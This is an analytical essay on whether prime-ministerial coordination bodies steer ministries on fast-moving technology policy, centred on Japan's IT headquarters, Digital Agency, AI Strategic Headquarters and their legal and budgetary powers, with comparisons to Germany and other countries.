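# Do prime-ministerial coordination bodies steer fast-moving technology policy?

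## What these bodies are and how to tell whether they steer

A coordination body is a council, headquarters or office under a head of government that is meant to align several ministries on one subject. Governments have set them up for information technology, space, cybersecurity and, lately, artificial intelligence. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister. It is much less clear whether such bodies steer, meaning whether they cause ministries to act, spend or respond differently from how they would have on their own. This matters for AI because the uses and dangers of a single model can fall to several ministries. The same model can help a hospital read scans and help an intruder break into the hospital's network. Models also change within months, while a budget takes a year. A government that tests a frontier model (an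 AI model among the most capable of its time) and finds it dangerous gains little unless a ministry acts on the finding. The testers may belong under the prime minister if a body there can get ministries to act, but otherwise they may be better off next to whoever holds the legal powers.

### How Japan divides its administration

Japan has used this form of body often since 2001, and its law shows the underlying difficulty unusually clearly. The constitution vests executive power in the cabinet as a group. The Kantei, the prime minister's office, provides the Cabinet Act in English as *The Cabinet Law* (1947). Under Article 3, the ministers divide administrative affairs among themselves, each taking charge of a share as the "competent Minister". Each competent minister heads a line ministry, one with its own jurisdiction, budget and staff, such as the economy ministry, METI. Article 6 lets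 the prime minister control and supervise the ministries only in accordance with policies decided at a cabinet meeting. Kamimura points out in *Policy-Making Powers of the Japanese Prime Minister after the 2001 Reforms* that the prime minister therefore needs the consent of colleagues who generally act as spokespersons for their ministries. The French constitution, by contrast, has the prime minister direct the government's actions outright.

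Under Article 7, the Japanese prime minister settles jurisdictional disputes between ministers after consulting the cabinet. Under Article 8, the prime minister may suspend a ministry's measure or order until the cabinet acts. The prime minister can therefore block a ministry's action without the cabinet, at least temporarily, but needs the cabinet to make a ministry act. In practice, this limit is somewhat looser because the prime minister also appoints the ministers and can keep any item off the cabinet's agenda.

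Lawyers call the arrangement *buntan kanri*, or divided administration. Nakagawa (中川, 2007), in *「分担管理原則」と公文書管理*, a study of public records management, found the "principle" so vague that one could not tell whether the constitution requires it or only ordinary statutes do. This matters because the Diet, Japan's parliament, could in principle let a headquarters give ministries orders only if the constitution does not require divided administration.

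Ministerial silos, the tendency of ministries to act only within their own jurisdiction and guard it against others, result partly from this law and partly from how officials' careers are structured. According to SGI's *Coordination*, a chapter in an international rating of how well countries govern themselves, Japanese civil servants follow fixed careers in the ministry that hired them, and the ministries compete for funds and power. Trust is high within a ministry, but information passes less easily between ministries, and rival ministries often launch competing initiatives on the same subject.

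Silos persist almost everywhere, not only in Japan. *The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters, 2018) lists reasons for this, including that organisations hoard information because it gives them power, fear for their budgets and staff, and define problems according to their professional training. Peters also describes how, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security decided that Americans would need passports to visit Canada and Mexico but failed to tell the State Department, which then faced the job of issuing millions of them. Another reason on the list, accountability, justifies keeping some separation between organisations. Auditors have to be able to follow the money and parliament has to know whom to hold responsible, so a coordination body that obscures both creates a new problem.

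### The 2001 reforms

Makihara's *The Role of the Kantei in Making Policy* describes the formal procedure before 2001. Ministries drafted policy, and when they clashed, the Cabinet Secretariat, the staff that most directly serves the prime minister and cabinet, sought a compromise. In 1997 the Administrative Reform Council, under Prime Minister Hashimoto Ryūtarō, blamed divided administration for impeding strategic and timely decisions that cut across ministries. The resulting reforms took effect in January 2001.

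They changed three things. A new clause in Article 4 of the Cabinet Act confirmed that the prime minister may propose basic policies at cabinet meetings; until then it had been unclear whether a prime minister could open the discussion. Article 12 gave the Cabinet Secretariat the job of planning and drafting policy as well as coordinating it. They also created a second central organisation, the Cabinet Office, with ministers of state for special subjects and councils in which ministers sit beside outside experts. In an official account, the Kantei (2001) explained that the Cabinet Office was to set a direction in advance, not only settle differences between ministries afterwards, while the Secretariat kept the highest and final coordinating role.

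The reforms changed who may start policy discussions and write the first draft, but they did not change Article 6 or who has to agree at the end. Writing the first draft still matters a good deal. When Prime Minister Koizumi Jun'ichirō set out to privatise the post office, a headquarters in the Secretariat, rather than the ministry responsible for postal affairs, worked out the strategy and drafted the bills.

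In 2015 the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) outlined a bill to move some subjects out of the centre and give the ministries themselves a power of "overall coordination". Japanese statutes use the same phrase for what a headquarters does. It means aligning ministries and does not by itself include giving them orders. Under Article 5 of the National Government Organization Act, as rendered by Japanese Law Translation, a minister now plans, drafts and coordinates across government on a specific important policy, within a basic policy that the cabinet has decided. Putting a subject under the prime minister is thus one of several options in Japanese law, and a well-placed lead ministry is the natural comparison.

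### The usual form of a strategy headquarters

A strategy headquarters is the Japanese version of a coordination body. A statute usually creates it, the prime minister chairs it and ministers are its members. One of the fullest descriptions of how these bodies work is the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) own review, *司令塔の更なる活性化に向けた検討・提言* (2014). It covers six "control towers", as officials call them, for science, IT, intellectual property, space, the oceans and territorial issues. The space and ocean headquarters consisted only of ministers, with outside experts in a separate committee. The science, IT and intellectual property bodies had both ministers and experts as members. Territorial issues had no ministerial body, only a meeting of senior officials.

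Each of these bodies has a secretariat in the Cabinet Secretariat, the Cabinet Office or both. Many of its officials are on secondment from a home ministry, to which they will return. The secretariat's location makes some difference, because the Cabinet Office can take on administrative tasks and so run a programme, which the Cabinet Secretariat cannot, while the Cabinet Secretariat deals with ministries from a higher position. Officials who took part in the review disagreed about how much this matters in practice, and some thought that neither office could do much without "hands and feet", meaning field offices. Such bodies are common enough that in January 2026 the Cabinet Secretariat and Cabinet Office (内閣官房・内閣府, 2026) announced the end of 69 councils and set an expiry date for 122 more.

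A headquarters mainly produces a basic plan, which lists policies and the ministries responsible for them. The headquarters drafts the plan, the cabinet approves it, the ministries carry it out, and the headquarters follows up. A headquarters spends money or runs anything itself only in exceptional cases. Its influence comes largely from the prime minister's presence, but a body that includes the prime minister and many ministers cannot meet often. The Cabinet Office suggested that the ministers most concerned hold smaller meetings between full meetings.

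The review also described how policies failed after everyone had agreed to them. Where no ministry clearly had the lead, each left the matter to the others. Some ministries avoided the work of negotiating with others or taking charge. Officials weakened some policies while carrying them out, to accommodate the groups affected, and technical problems stalled some measures. A government office has little reason to invent failures in its own system, so this part deserves more trust than the long list of achievements.

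The agreement may be the weakest point, because a plan that needs the consent of every ministry in it may contain only what the ministries already meant to do. The review warned against policies that only collect existing measures.

### Negative and positive coordination

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes negative from positive coordination. He studied the German federal ministries with Renate Mayntz in the 1970s, and *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr 1994) restates their findings. In negative coordination, one ministry writes a proposal and the others check it only for harm to themselves. The German cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries were in open dispute, so drafters left out whatever might draw an objection. In positive coordination, the ministries design a policy together, aiming for a better one than any of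 them would have produced alone, though each still has its own jurisdiction to protect. These findings should apply fairly well to Japan, because ministers in both countries run their departments on their own responsibility.

Negative coordination takes little effort, because it only requires asking ministries whether they object. But the room for new policy shrinks fast as the number of ministries grows. Suppose that their interests are unrelated, and that a proposal that suits one ministry has an even chance of suiting each of the others. With n ministries, the chance that a proposal attractive to one is acceptable to all is then 1/2^(n−1), or one half for two ministries, one in 16 for five and one in 512 for ten. Real ministries share some interests and can offer each other something in return for dropping objections, so these figures are not forecasts, but the chance of agreement does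 seem to fall as more ministries are involved.

Fast-moving technology creates a worse problem. Scharpf and Mohr note that when outside events make an existing policy worse, pure negative coordination blocks any adjustment for as long as one party is still better off without the change. Policy can therefore be delayed without anyone planning it.

Positive coordination can avoid this, and it is hard to do. Searching for a better solution requires that people share what they know. Bargaining over who gets the money and the authority rewards those who keep their cards hidden, and a ministry that shares freely may find that its neighbour has exploited it. Costs also climb steeply with the number of parties. In a computer simulation of these methods, Scharpf and Mohr got good results at moderate cost from a mixture: a fairly small group designs the policy, then has to clear it with everyone else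 and compensate those whom it would hurt. Translated to a headquarters, that would mean three or four ministries doing the drafting and the rest of the cabinet checking the result. (The translation is an extrapolation; the simulation contained no ministries, only abstract actors with payoffs.)

Timing may help too. Scharpf and Mohr cite research on telecommunications in which committees agreed on technical standards fairly easily before the technologies were on the market, but with extreme difficulty once competing products were on sale. By analogy, a new subject is probably easiest to divide among ministries before each has a programme and an industry attached to it.

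Setting up a joint body does not determine which kind of coordination a government gets. Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert (2016), in *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?*, studied three German working groups, on climate adaptation, immigration and raw materials. They read the policy documents and conducted 24 interviews, mostly with ministry officials, asking among other things who wrote the first draft and what happened when members disagreed. If one ministry holds the lead and the others defend their own responsibilities, the group practises negative coordination. The three groups differed in how far they moved beyond this, and the researchers treat the two kinds of coordination as ends of a continuum.

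Peters reproduces a finer, nine-step scale by Les Metcalfe. From lowest to highest, the steps are independent decisions by ministers, exchange of information, consultation, avoidance of open divergence, search for agreement, arbitration, limits on ministries, central priorities and a strategy for the whole government. A strategy headquarters has a mandate for the top two steps, but its staff may well spend most of their time around the third and fourth, consultation and avoiding open divergence.

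### Which foreign bodies compare

The OECD's *Building Centre of Government Capabilities to Steer and Deliver Complex Priorities* defines the centre of government as the body or bodies that advise and support the top of the executive and the council of ministers. A foreign body is comparable to a Japanese headquarters if it belongs to the centre of government, covers one subject that several ministries share, and leaves most of the execution to them. The subject need not be technology. Ireland's Child Poverty and Well-being Programme Office, set up in 2023, closely resembles a Japanese headquarters because it sits in the prime minister's department, convenes the other departments, and manages no budget or programmes. A technology ministry or regulator does not meet these criteria because it has its own jurisdiction to administer and defend, but it still matters as the alternative to a coordination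 body.

There is no shortage of candidates. In an OECD survey, the centre of government led policy coordination in 23 of 26 countries.

Comparisons with presidential systems need more care. A US president holds the executive power alone and needs no cabinet vote to direct a department, so a White House office with the president's backing faces no equivalent of Article 6 of Japan's Cabinet Act. But Congress writes the departments' duties and appropriates their money, and the president cannot count on a majority there as a prime minister usually can. Silos also persist in the US system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)* describes "tribalism" among federal agencies and the difficulty of getting them to speak with one voice. This suggests that rewriting the Cabinet Act would not be enough to remove silos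 in Japan.

### Three tests, and what they have to be compared with

Activity at the centre is easy to count. Kamimura found that the Cabinet Secretariat had charge of three laws from the years 1947 to 2000 and of 32 from 2001 to 2016. The Cabinet Office's list of permanent functions grew from 60 to 90 in thirteen years. These figures are good evidence that work moved towards the prime minister. They do not tell us whether a ministry did anything that it would otherwise have left undone, and a headquarters that staples together the ministries' own wishes would produce much the same numbers. Three questions come closer to steering:

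1. Did a ministry give up or change something, such as a rule, a programme or a piece of jurisdiction, that it wanted to keep?
2. Did money, or the order in which things happened, follow the priorities that the body had stated?
3. When something went wrong, did the government handle the incident faster or better?

The post office case passes the concession test because a ministry lost the job of drafting a law central to its own business. The money test is easier to fake, since a ministry can relabel an old budget line, so only shifts between lines or between ministries count. Judging the response to an incident requires a baseline, because a quick press conference doesn't show that a body steered. The baseline can be an earlier incident of the same kind or the same incident in another country.

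All three face the same difficulty, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the body. The OECD found that the centre commonly takes on an issue when it is politically salient, when no ministry clearly has the lead, or when it cuts across ministries with competing interests. Political salience makes the body look more effective than it is, since budgets and attention were already rising and would have kept rising without it. The other two conditions can make it look less effective, since it inherits issues on which ministries had already failed to cooperate. These errors do not necessarily cancel out. In Ireland, child poverty was a personal priority of the prime minister, so it is hard to separate what the office achieved from what a determined prime minister would have achieved by asking departments directly.

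Japan offers a rough way to separate the effect of institutions from that of leaders, because different prime ministers have worked with nearly the same institutions. Makihara credits Koizumi with taking full advantage of the new machinery, and finds that the next three prime ministers stumbled with it, each lasting about a year. Kamimura concludes instead that structure matters more than personality, because Abe Shinzō had less personal flair than Koizumi but stayed in office longer. But Abe was also one of the three who stumbled, in 2006 and 2007. Most of the structure was the same in his long second term, though it had gained some powers, notably a bureau that gave the centre a say in about 600 senior appointments. The safest reading is that the 2001 reforms made steering possible, but only for a prime minister who wanted to steer and knew how. A success under one strong leader is therefore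 weak evidence that the headquarters itself made the difference.

Kinds of evidence differ in what they can show about whether a body steers. Audits are strongest on money and on whether planned measures were carried out, since auditors have access to the accounts, but auditors seldom ask what would have happened without the plan. Official inquiries can reconstruct an incident hour by hour and show who waited for whom, but they tend to follow disasters, so they are better evidence of how coordination fails than of how often it does. Case studies with interviews, like the German one, can identify when a ministry gave way, though officials may exaggerate their own role. Comparisons across countries or prime ministers come closest to showing what would have happened without the body, but their conclusions are the easiest to challenge because so much else varies too. The most convincing single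 finding would be a ministry that objected on the record, lost, and then did what the coordination body had asked.

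## Legal authority over ministries

A ministry that objects to a plan can often respond by waiting. Whether this works depends partly on the coordination body's legal powers, which can range from calling another meeting to taking the job away from the ministry. Japan has tried most of that range for information technology since 2001, and its politicians have been fairly open about why they kept changing the law.

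### A ladder of powers

The powers that a body can hold over a ministry fall roughly into seven steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. Convene ministers or officials. A ministry has to turn up, but it can simply defend its existing position.
2. Request documents and explanations, which shows the body what a ministry is doing, provided the ministry answers fully.
3. Issue guidelines on how ministries should carry out a policy.
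4. Evaluate what they did, which can embarrass a ministry that ignored the guidelines.
5. Recommend. A recommendation power is a legal right to tell a ministry formally what it should do. The ministry must consider the recommendation but can decline it.
6. Order, so that a ministry that refuses is breaking the law.
7. Take over the function, after which the ministry's consent no longer matters.

The power to give orders is the hardest of these powers to grant in Japan, because Article 6 of the Cabinet Act binds even the prime minister to cabinet decisions. The table compares four arrangements by the powers their own laws expressly grant, though a prime minister can always ask informally for more than those laws provide.

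| Power | IT Strategic Headquarters (2001) | With a government chief information officer (2013) | Digital Agency (2021) | AI Strategic Headquarters (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a council of ministers | Yes |
| Request documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issue guidelines | No | Yes | Yes, for information systems | No |
| Evaluate | Only progress towards targets | Yes | Yes, for information systems | No |
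| Recommend | No | Yes, by the prime minister | Yes, by the digital minister | Not in its own act |
| Order | No | No | No, but the minister can ask the prime minister to use Article 6 | No |
| Take over | No | No | Yes, for some systems | No |

### The IT Strategic Headquarters

Japan's *Basic Act on the Formation of an Advanced Information and Telecommunications Network Society* (2000; Japanese Law Translation) took effect on 6 January 2001 and set up the IT Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister headed it, and its members were all the other ministers and some outside experts. The headquarters prepared a government-wide programme and deliberated on important strategies. It could ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, opinions and explanations, and the prime minister could direct its own officials. It also had to check how far the government had met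 the programme's targets and publish the result. The act did not assign anyone to assess individual ministries, and it set no consequence for a ministry that missed its target.

Expectations were still high. Sakata's commentary for the NLI Research Institute, *デジタル庁が目指す縦割り行政の打破* (坂田, 2021), recalls that Prime Minister Mori Yoshirō told the headquarters on 22 January 2001 that he would use it to get rid of the harm done by administrative silos.

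What followed was mixed. Takamatsu, Wakao and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Government in Japan*, recount that the government met important early targets, such as wider internet access, ahead of schedule. A second strategy in 2003 turned to how people used the technology, and included public services that few of them used. By 2010 the government's strategy was stressing cooperation between ministries, which suggests that it had not got enough of it in the first nine years. (Four of the five researchers worked for the Digital Agency, the headquarters' successor, so they had some reason to stress the earlier shortcomings.)

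The difference between the two strategies makes sense given the headquarters' powers. The 2000 act gave the private sector the leading role, and a telephone company can lay cable without a ministry giving anything up. But moving a government service online may require a ministry to change its forms, its software and perhaps its rules. The headquarters could only convene meetings and ask questions, so it could do little more than try to persuade ministries to make those changes.

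### The chief information officer of 2013

Until 2013, the people in a position to judge the ministries' work were mostly the ministers who ran them. That year the government gave a new chief information officer (CIO) in the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) the job of monitoring the ministries. The Secretariat's outline of the bill presents the post as a way to strengthen overall coordination. The CIO became a member of the headquarters and could, on its behalf, draw up plans across ministries, set a policy for their spending estimates, write guidelines and evaluate what the ministries had done.

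Japanese Law Translation's later version of the same act also contains an indirect power to recommend. The CIO gave an opinion or a report to the prime minister, who could then make a recommendation to the ministry concerned. This power therefore existed before the Digital Agency, a fact that accounts of the agency tend to leave out.

The clause probably added little to the prime minister's power over ministers. A prime minister can already telephone a minister, and a formal letter of advice from the person who appointed them is hardly stronger. The clause did give the CIO a way to bring a stubborn ministry to the prime minister's attention. But the CIO had to persuade the prime minister each time, and the clause did not require the ministry to respect the recommendation or report what it had done about it.

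Looking back in August 2021, two people thought the whole arrangement was too weak. *Private sector key to the success of Japan's digital agency* (Mukoyama, 2021) lists the CIO post among several sensible reforms that never had enough priority to secure authority or staff. Taira Masaaki told The Japan Times that the headquarters was too small and its authority too weak to overcome the structural problems. As a former state minister responsible for IT policy, he knew the headquarters from the inside, but he was also arguing for its replacement.

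### What the pandemic exposed

In 2020 ministries suddenly had to deliver services online, and several failed. Inefficient online applications delayed a ¥100,000 cash payment to residents. Mukoyama recounts that the government suspended an online system for employment subsidies immediately after opening it. Procedures that required a personal seal on paper kept people from working at home. Hirai Takuya, the minister for digital reform, called these failures a "digital defeat".

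According to a summary of its decision of 25 December 2020, the cabinet planned to rewrite the 2000 act completely and set up a Digital Agency because the response to the virus had exposed delays in digitalisation. The agency was to have strong powers of overall coordination, such as the recommendation power, and was to build important systems itself.

Sakata summarises a fuller diagnosis that Hirai gave the Diet in March 2021. Hirai said the headquarters' staff office had been coordinating all along, but it could not govern itself properly because so many of its staff were on loan from ministries and companies and they changed so often. He thought the biggest problem was that each ministry built its own systems without considering how they would work with anyone else's.

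Only some of the failures of 2020 look like failures of legal authority. One is the duplicated systems. Each ministry bought its own, and some ordered the same thing from the same supplier, which a body with the right to forbid it could have stopped. But the health ministry, in its own report, blamed the failure of its contact-tracing app on a shortage of officials who understood how to develop and manage an app, and a right to give the ministry instructions would not have supplied them. The cash payments depended partly on more than 1,700 local governments with different IT systems, which a power over ministries reaches only indirectly. Too little authority was thus one problem among several, and perhaps the easiest to fix by passing a law.

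### The Digital Agency

The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021 and replaced both the headquarters and the CIO. Under the *Act on the Establishment of the Digital Agency* (Japanese Law Translation, 2021), the prime minister heads the agency and a digital minister oversees its work. The act also sets up a council within the agency, made up of the prime minister, all the other ministers and some appointed officials, so Japan in effect kept the old form of coordination and attached an operating organisation to it.

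Article 8 sets out what the minister can do when another ministry resists. The minister can first ask for documents and explanations, and can then make a recommendation, which the head of the other ministry "must fully respect". The minister can then require a report on how that ministry responded. If that is not enough, the minister can propose that the prime minister act under Article 6 of the Cabinet Act.

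This power is considerably stronger than the 2013 version because the digital minister can now start the process without the prime minister. A ministry also has to account for its response. But ministries face no penalty for failing in their duty to respect a recommendation, and Sakata notes that recommendations are not considered legally binding. At the last stage, the prime minister can act on an earlier cabinet decision if one already covers the point. Otherwise the matter goes back to the cabinet, where the minister who refused the recommendation can object again.

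The recommendation power also covers only part of the agency's field. It applies to the tasks in the first paragraph of Article 4, which concern general policy for a digital society and getting ministries to carry it out. It largely excludes cybersecurity policy, because the act leaves the promotion of important cybersecurity measures to a separate law.

The second paragraph of Article 4 makes the more radical change by giving the agency functions of its own, including comprehensive policy on the national identification number, the systems that ministries share, and oversight of ministries' information system projects. The agency can run a project itself or have a ministry run it according to the agency's plan, using money the agency has requested for the whole government. In these areas, it can act directly instead of making recommendations. The exceptions are large and include national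 security systems and the parts of electronic identification that other ministries kept. The text does not show whether a ministry fought for each exception.

### A power that may work without being used

It is unclear from published accounts whether a digital minister has ever issued a formal recommendation. Takamatsu and colleagues described the power in 2024 but gave no example of its use. They cite an August 2022 article in the *Mainichi Shimbun*, which asked in its headline whether Kōno Tarō, then the digital minister, would be able to draw the "heirloom sword", a Japanese idiom for a last resort held in reserve. The headline suggests that people saw the power this way a year after the agency opened, but it does not show whether a minister had used it before or has used it since.

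If the power has not been used, ministries may be ignoring it because they know that no minister wants a public quarrel with a colleague and that a recommendation cannot bind them anyway. Or it may work so well that nobody needs to use it, because a ministry that expects to lose will give way quietly during drafting.

Both are possible under the same law, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose a ministry suffers harm C if it gives way quietly and a larger harm D if it loses in public, and it believes the digital minister will issue a recommendation and prevail with probability q. The expected harm from resisting is qD, so the ministry does better to give way if q is greater than C/D. If a public defeat would hurt twice as much as a quiet concession, the threat works only when the ministry thinks its chance of losing is above 50%.

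The duty to "fully respect" a recommendation mostly raises D, because a minister who refuses has to explain why the ministry disregarded a statutory duty. The act raises q less, because q depends on how willing the digital minister is to enter a conflict and how willing the prime minister is to take sides. So a clause that deters ministries from refusing under one prime minister may have no effect under the next.

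Records of disputes from before and after 2021 would help distinguish the two readings, especially disputes over policy that did not involve IT spending. The same reform gave the agency influence over ministries' IT budgets, so a ministry that has become more cooperative about its software may simply want the money. If the threat of a recommendation works by itself, ministries should also have become more willing to give way on rules and procedures that the agency does not fund. Hirai had every reason to advertise the new powers, yet he said that breaking down silos effectively would take the ministries' cooperation, which fits a modest threat better than a strong one.

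Governments have continued to give coordination bodies the power to make recommendations to ministries. The prime minister heads the new disaster agency, which opened on 2 November 2026, and its minister has the right to recommend improvements to other ministries. 神戸新聞's *防災庁始動で何が変わるか* (2026), a newspaper article based on a lecture by the disaster researcher Kawata Yoshiaki, describes it as a "meddlesome agency". According to the Kantei, Prime Minister Takaichi told the staff at its opening to act as a strong control tower, looking out for silos and getting the ministries moving. The continued use of this power is weak evidence that it works, because it is very easy to grant and the ministries can tolerate it.

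### The AI Strategic Headquarters

Between these two agencies, Japan set up a body for AI with a much shorter list of powers. All of the AI Promotion Act was in force by 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府). Chapter IV deals with the AI Strategic Headquarters. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), its most important provisions run as follows:

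- Article 20 gives the headquarters its tasks, which are to draft the AI basic plan and promote its implementation, to plan and propose important measures, and to carry out overall coordination.
- Articles 21 to 24 make the prime minister the chair, make the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister the deputies, and bring in every other minister as a member. Unlike the IT headquarters of 2001, it has no outside experts as members. Article 22 lets the chair direct and supervise personnel, but only the headquarters' own.
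- Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents, opinions, explanations and "other necessary cooperation" from ministries, local governments and public corporations. Where it finds this particularly necessary, it can ask anyone else too, which would include AI companies.
- Article 26 assigns the office work to the Cabinet Office.

These articles do not let the headquarters give orders or make formal recommendations to ministries. Article 13 provides for guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, but it gives that job to the national government in general. There is also no official like the CIO with personal responsibility for evaluating ministries. On paper, then, the AI body that Japan created in 2025 resembles the IT body that it created in 2001 and later replaced as too weak.

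If government testers found that a new model could break into hospital networks, the headquarters could call in the health minister, ask what hospitals have done to protect themselves, and write a measure into the next revision of the plan. It could not require the health ministry to send hospitals an instruction by the end of the week. That limit would not matter if the health minister agreed to send one. If the minister thought the warning exaggerated, or thought hospital security was somebody else's job, the prime minister would have to settle the disagreement some other way.

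Two things make the position less weak than Chapter IV alone suggests. The first is another statute. The AI Promotion Act adds AI to the list of subjects in the Cabinet Office's own founding act, and Article 12 of that act lets a minister of state for a special subject make recommendations to other ministries. An AI minister who holds such an appointment therefore probably has a recommendation power by that route. (Takamatsu and colleagues write that other ministries and agencies lack the digital minister's authority, which is too sweeping if it includes ministers of state in the Cabinet Office.)

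The plan itself may also help, because the cabinet decides on the draft under Article 18. That seems to satisfy Article 6 of the Cabinet Act and let the prime minister enforce whatever the plan settles. The prime minister would need specific commitments to enforce, such as "the health ministry will warn hospitals within three days of a finding", rather than general ones such as "ministries will cooperate closely". But ministries have to agree to the text, and they have good reason to prefer general commitments.

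The act's powers may be modest because it is mainly a law to promote AI, and ministries rarely need to be forced to promote something. It is harder to make them restrain an industry they support or spend scarce money on defences. The amendment that the government outlined in November 2026 would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties. But the duties described in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) would fall on AI providers, so they would not by themselves settle a dispute between ministries.

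### Germany's move from the Chancellery to a ministry

Germany's constitution creates a similar difficulty. Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, the chancellor sets the general guidelines of policy, each minister runs a department independently within them, and the cabinet resolves disputes between ministers. The chancellor can set a guideline without a cabinet vote, and on this point has more formal authority than a Japanese prime minister, although coalition partners limit its use.

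In Germany, digital policy moved away from the chancellor. Angela Merkel's last government, from 2018, had a minister of state for digitisation in the Chancellery, while the ministries kept their own responsibilities and programmes. The next government added digital affairs to the transport ministry and left the digitisation of public administration largely with the interior ministry. In May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz created a Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation by organisational decree and transferred responsibilities to it from the Chancellery and several ministries.

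Japan and Germany both began with coordination at the centre and later moved functions into a single organisation. Japan's remained formally under the prime minister, while Germany's was put under an ordinary minister. The German arrangement makes it clearer whom parliament should hold responsible. But it also creates another department with a jurisdiction to defend, and the digital minister does not outrank the interior minister when they disagree. The ministry is too new to tell whether it gets more cooperation from other ministries than the Chancellery did.

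German chancellors rarely invoke their formal guideline power openly, but Chancellor Olaf Scholz did so in October 2022, when the coalition parties could not agree how long to keep the last three nuclear power stations running. He wrote to the three ministers concerned, cited the power, and told them to prepare the law for all three stations to run until April 2023 at the latest. They did so, although the Greens had wanted to close one of the stations earlier and the Free Democrats had wanted to run all of them for longer. The case is not about digital policy, but it is a clear case of steering, and it suggests that a power can still be effective after long disuse.

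### Legal power and the prime minister's backing

People who have worked in governments often say that none of these clauses matters much next to the prime minister's personal support. This claim is hard to test because observers are tempted to infer the support from the outcome, assuming it was strong if a ministry obeyed and half-hearted if it did not. A better test would use evidence of support that does not depend on whether the ministry gave way, such as public commitments or the prime minister's time.

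A coordination body can be weak even when the prime minister chairs it. Nine prime ministers headed Japan's IT Strategic Headquarters between 2001 and 2021, as the law required, but politicians of the governing party still ended up calling it weak.

The founding of the Digital Agency is better evidence for the claim. Suga Yoshihide made it a flagship policy on becoming prime minister in September 2020, and the agency opened within a year. Hirai credited Suga's leadership for getting it done in effectively ten months (Jiji Press, 2021). Praise from Suga's own minister is weak evidence, but the speed and the transfer of functions from existing ministries to the new agency are both documented. Suga's government also began pushing ministries to drop personal seals from their procedures as soon as it took office, a year before the Digital Agency's recommendation power existed.

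But a prime minister's support can disappear quickly. Tanaka Hideaki, a professor and former finance ministry official, told The Japan Times in August 2021 that Suga, under growing criticism for his handling of the pandemic, could not devote much political capital to red tape. Suga was leaving office within weeks of the agency's opening. His successor, Kishida Fumio, had his own digital slogan. The agency kept its powers and systems through the change, and its staff grew from about 600 at the start to over 1,000 by 2024, according to Takamatsu and colleagues.

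So the claim holds better for some powers than for others. Ministries respond to meetings, requests and recommendations mainly when they believe the prime minister will side with the body, and a law can do little to create that belief. Taking over a ministry's function requires a great deal of support when the law passes but much less afterwards, because the ministry no longer controls the function. A prime minister who cares about a subject can use such a law to transfer functions, and later prime ministers will inherit the new arrangement. The AI Promotion Act transferred no ministry's functions to the AI Strategic Headquarters, so the headquarters depends more than the Digital Agency does on the interest of whoever is prime minister.

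## Control of budgets and procurement

Control over money gives a coordination body some influence even where it cannot give orders, because a ministry can decline a recommendation but still has to pay for its next computer system. The body can hold the budget itself and pass money on to ministries, as Japan's Digital Agency does. It can approve or refuse what ministries spend from their own budgets, as the UK's Government Digital Service did. It can also run a fund for work that crosses ministries, as Japan's science and technology council does.

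### Japan's consolidated IT budget

Before 2021, the Japanese government's chief information officer reviewed ministries' IT spending but held none of the money. In *令和3年度行政事業レビューシート* (2021), the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) put the budget for running the post at ¥310 million to ¥360 million a year from fiscal 2018 to 2020.

The Digital Agency, by contrast, requests the money for ministries' systems in one sum and then allocates it to them. The finance ministry (財務省) put the agency's fiscal 2026 budget at ¥519.8 billion, including ¥499.0 billion for information systems, of which only ¥130.2 billion was for systems that the agency builds and runs itself. Ministries run the rest, though they build some of the larger systems jointly with the agency.

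The money moves in four steps:

1. A ministry plans a project, and the agency reviews it before the budget request. Among other things, the agency checks whether the ministry could use a shared cloud or network instead of building its own.
2. The agency sends the finance ministry a single request covering all the systems.
3. The finance ministry settles the amount, and the cabinet and the Diet approve it.
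4. The agency passes the money on, reviews projects again while ministries are spending it, and can judge that a project needs correcting or stopping.

The agency requests funds on behalf of the ministries, but the finance ministry still decides how much to provide. The agency's January 2025 evaluation lists requests of ¥555.6 billion for fiscal 2023, ¥567.0 billion for 2024 and ¥579.0 billion for 2025. The initial budgets were 13%, 15% and 21% lower. Ministries may have recovered some of the difference, because supplementary budgets add money later in the year. The November 2025 supplementary budget added at least ¥119 billion.

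The consolidated budget also covers only about half of the government's IT spending. In a 2024 survey, the finance ministry counted ¥480.3 billion inside it and ¥516.2 billion outside it in that year's initial budgets. Most of the money outside is in special accounts, which the government keeps separate from the main budget. The health ministry is the extreme case, spending ¥38.5 billion on IT from the consolidated budget in fiscal 2022 and ¥253.4 billion from elsewhere, some of it in grants to other bodies. The agency therefore has much less financial control over the health ministry, whose contact-tracing app failed in 2020, than the size of the agency's budget suggests.

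### What the agency's reviews achieved

The Digital Agency (デジタル庁) reviews many projects with few people. It reported in *政府情報システムの運用コスト削減に係る取組（R2-R7）のR5決算に基づく進捗状況について* (2025) that its reviews rose from 1,290 in fiscal 2022 to 3,107 in fiscal 2024. The team had 57 members in 2024, including part-timers and people with other duties, so each member averaged more than one review a week. Reviewers recorded 205 criticisms in 2022 and 317 in 2023, or roughly one for every six or seven reviews. Ministries may have fixed problems in advance, or reviewers may not have had time to find them.

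A better test is the government's target of cutting the cost of running and modifying its systems by 30% between fiscal 2020 and 2025. The agency calculated that costs had fallen by 8% by 2023, after excluding ¥64 billion of spending that it judged to be beyond ministries' control, such as replacing software that the supplier no longer supported. Without that adjustment, costs had risen by about 4%, from ¥538.3 billion to ¥560.5 billion. Some adjustment is fair, since a ministry can't refuse to implement a new law, and the agency checked the claims one by one. But the agency was assessing a programme it was responsible for, and even its own figure was far short of the target with two years to go.

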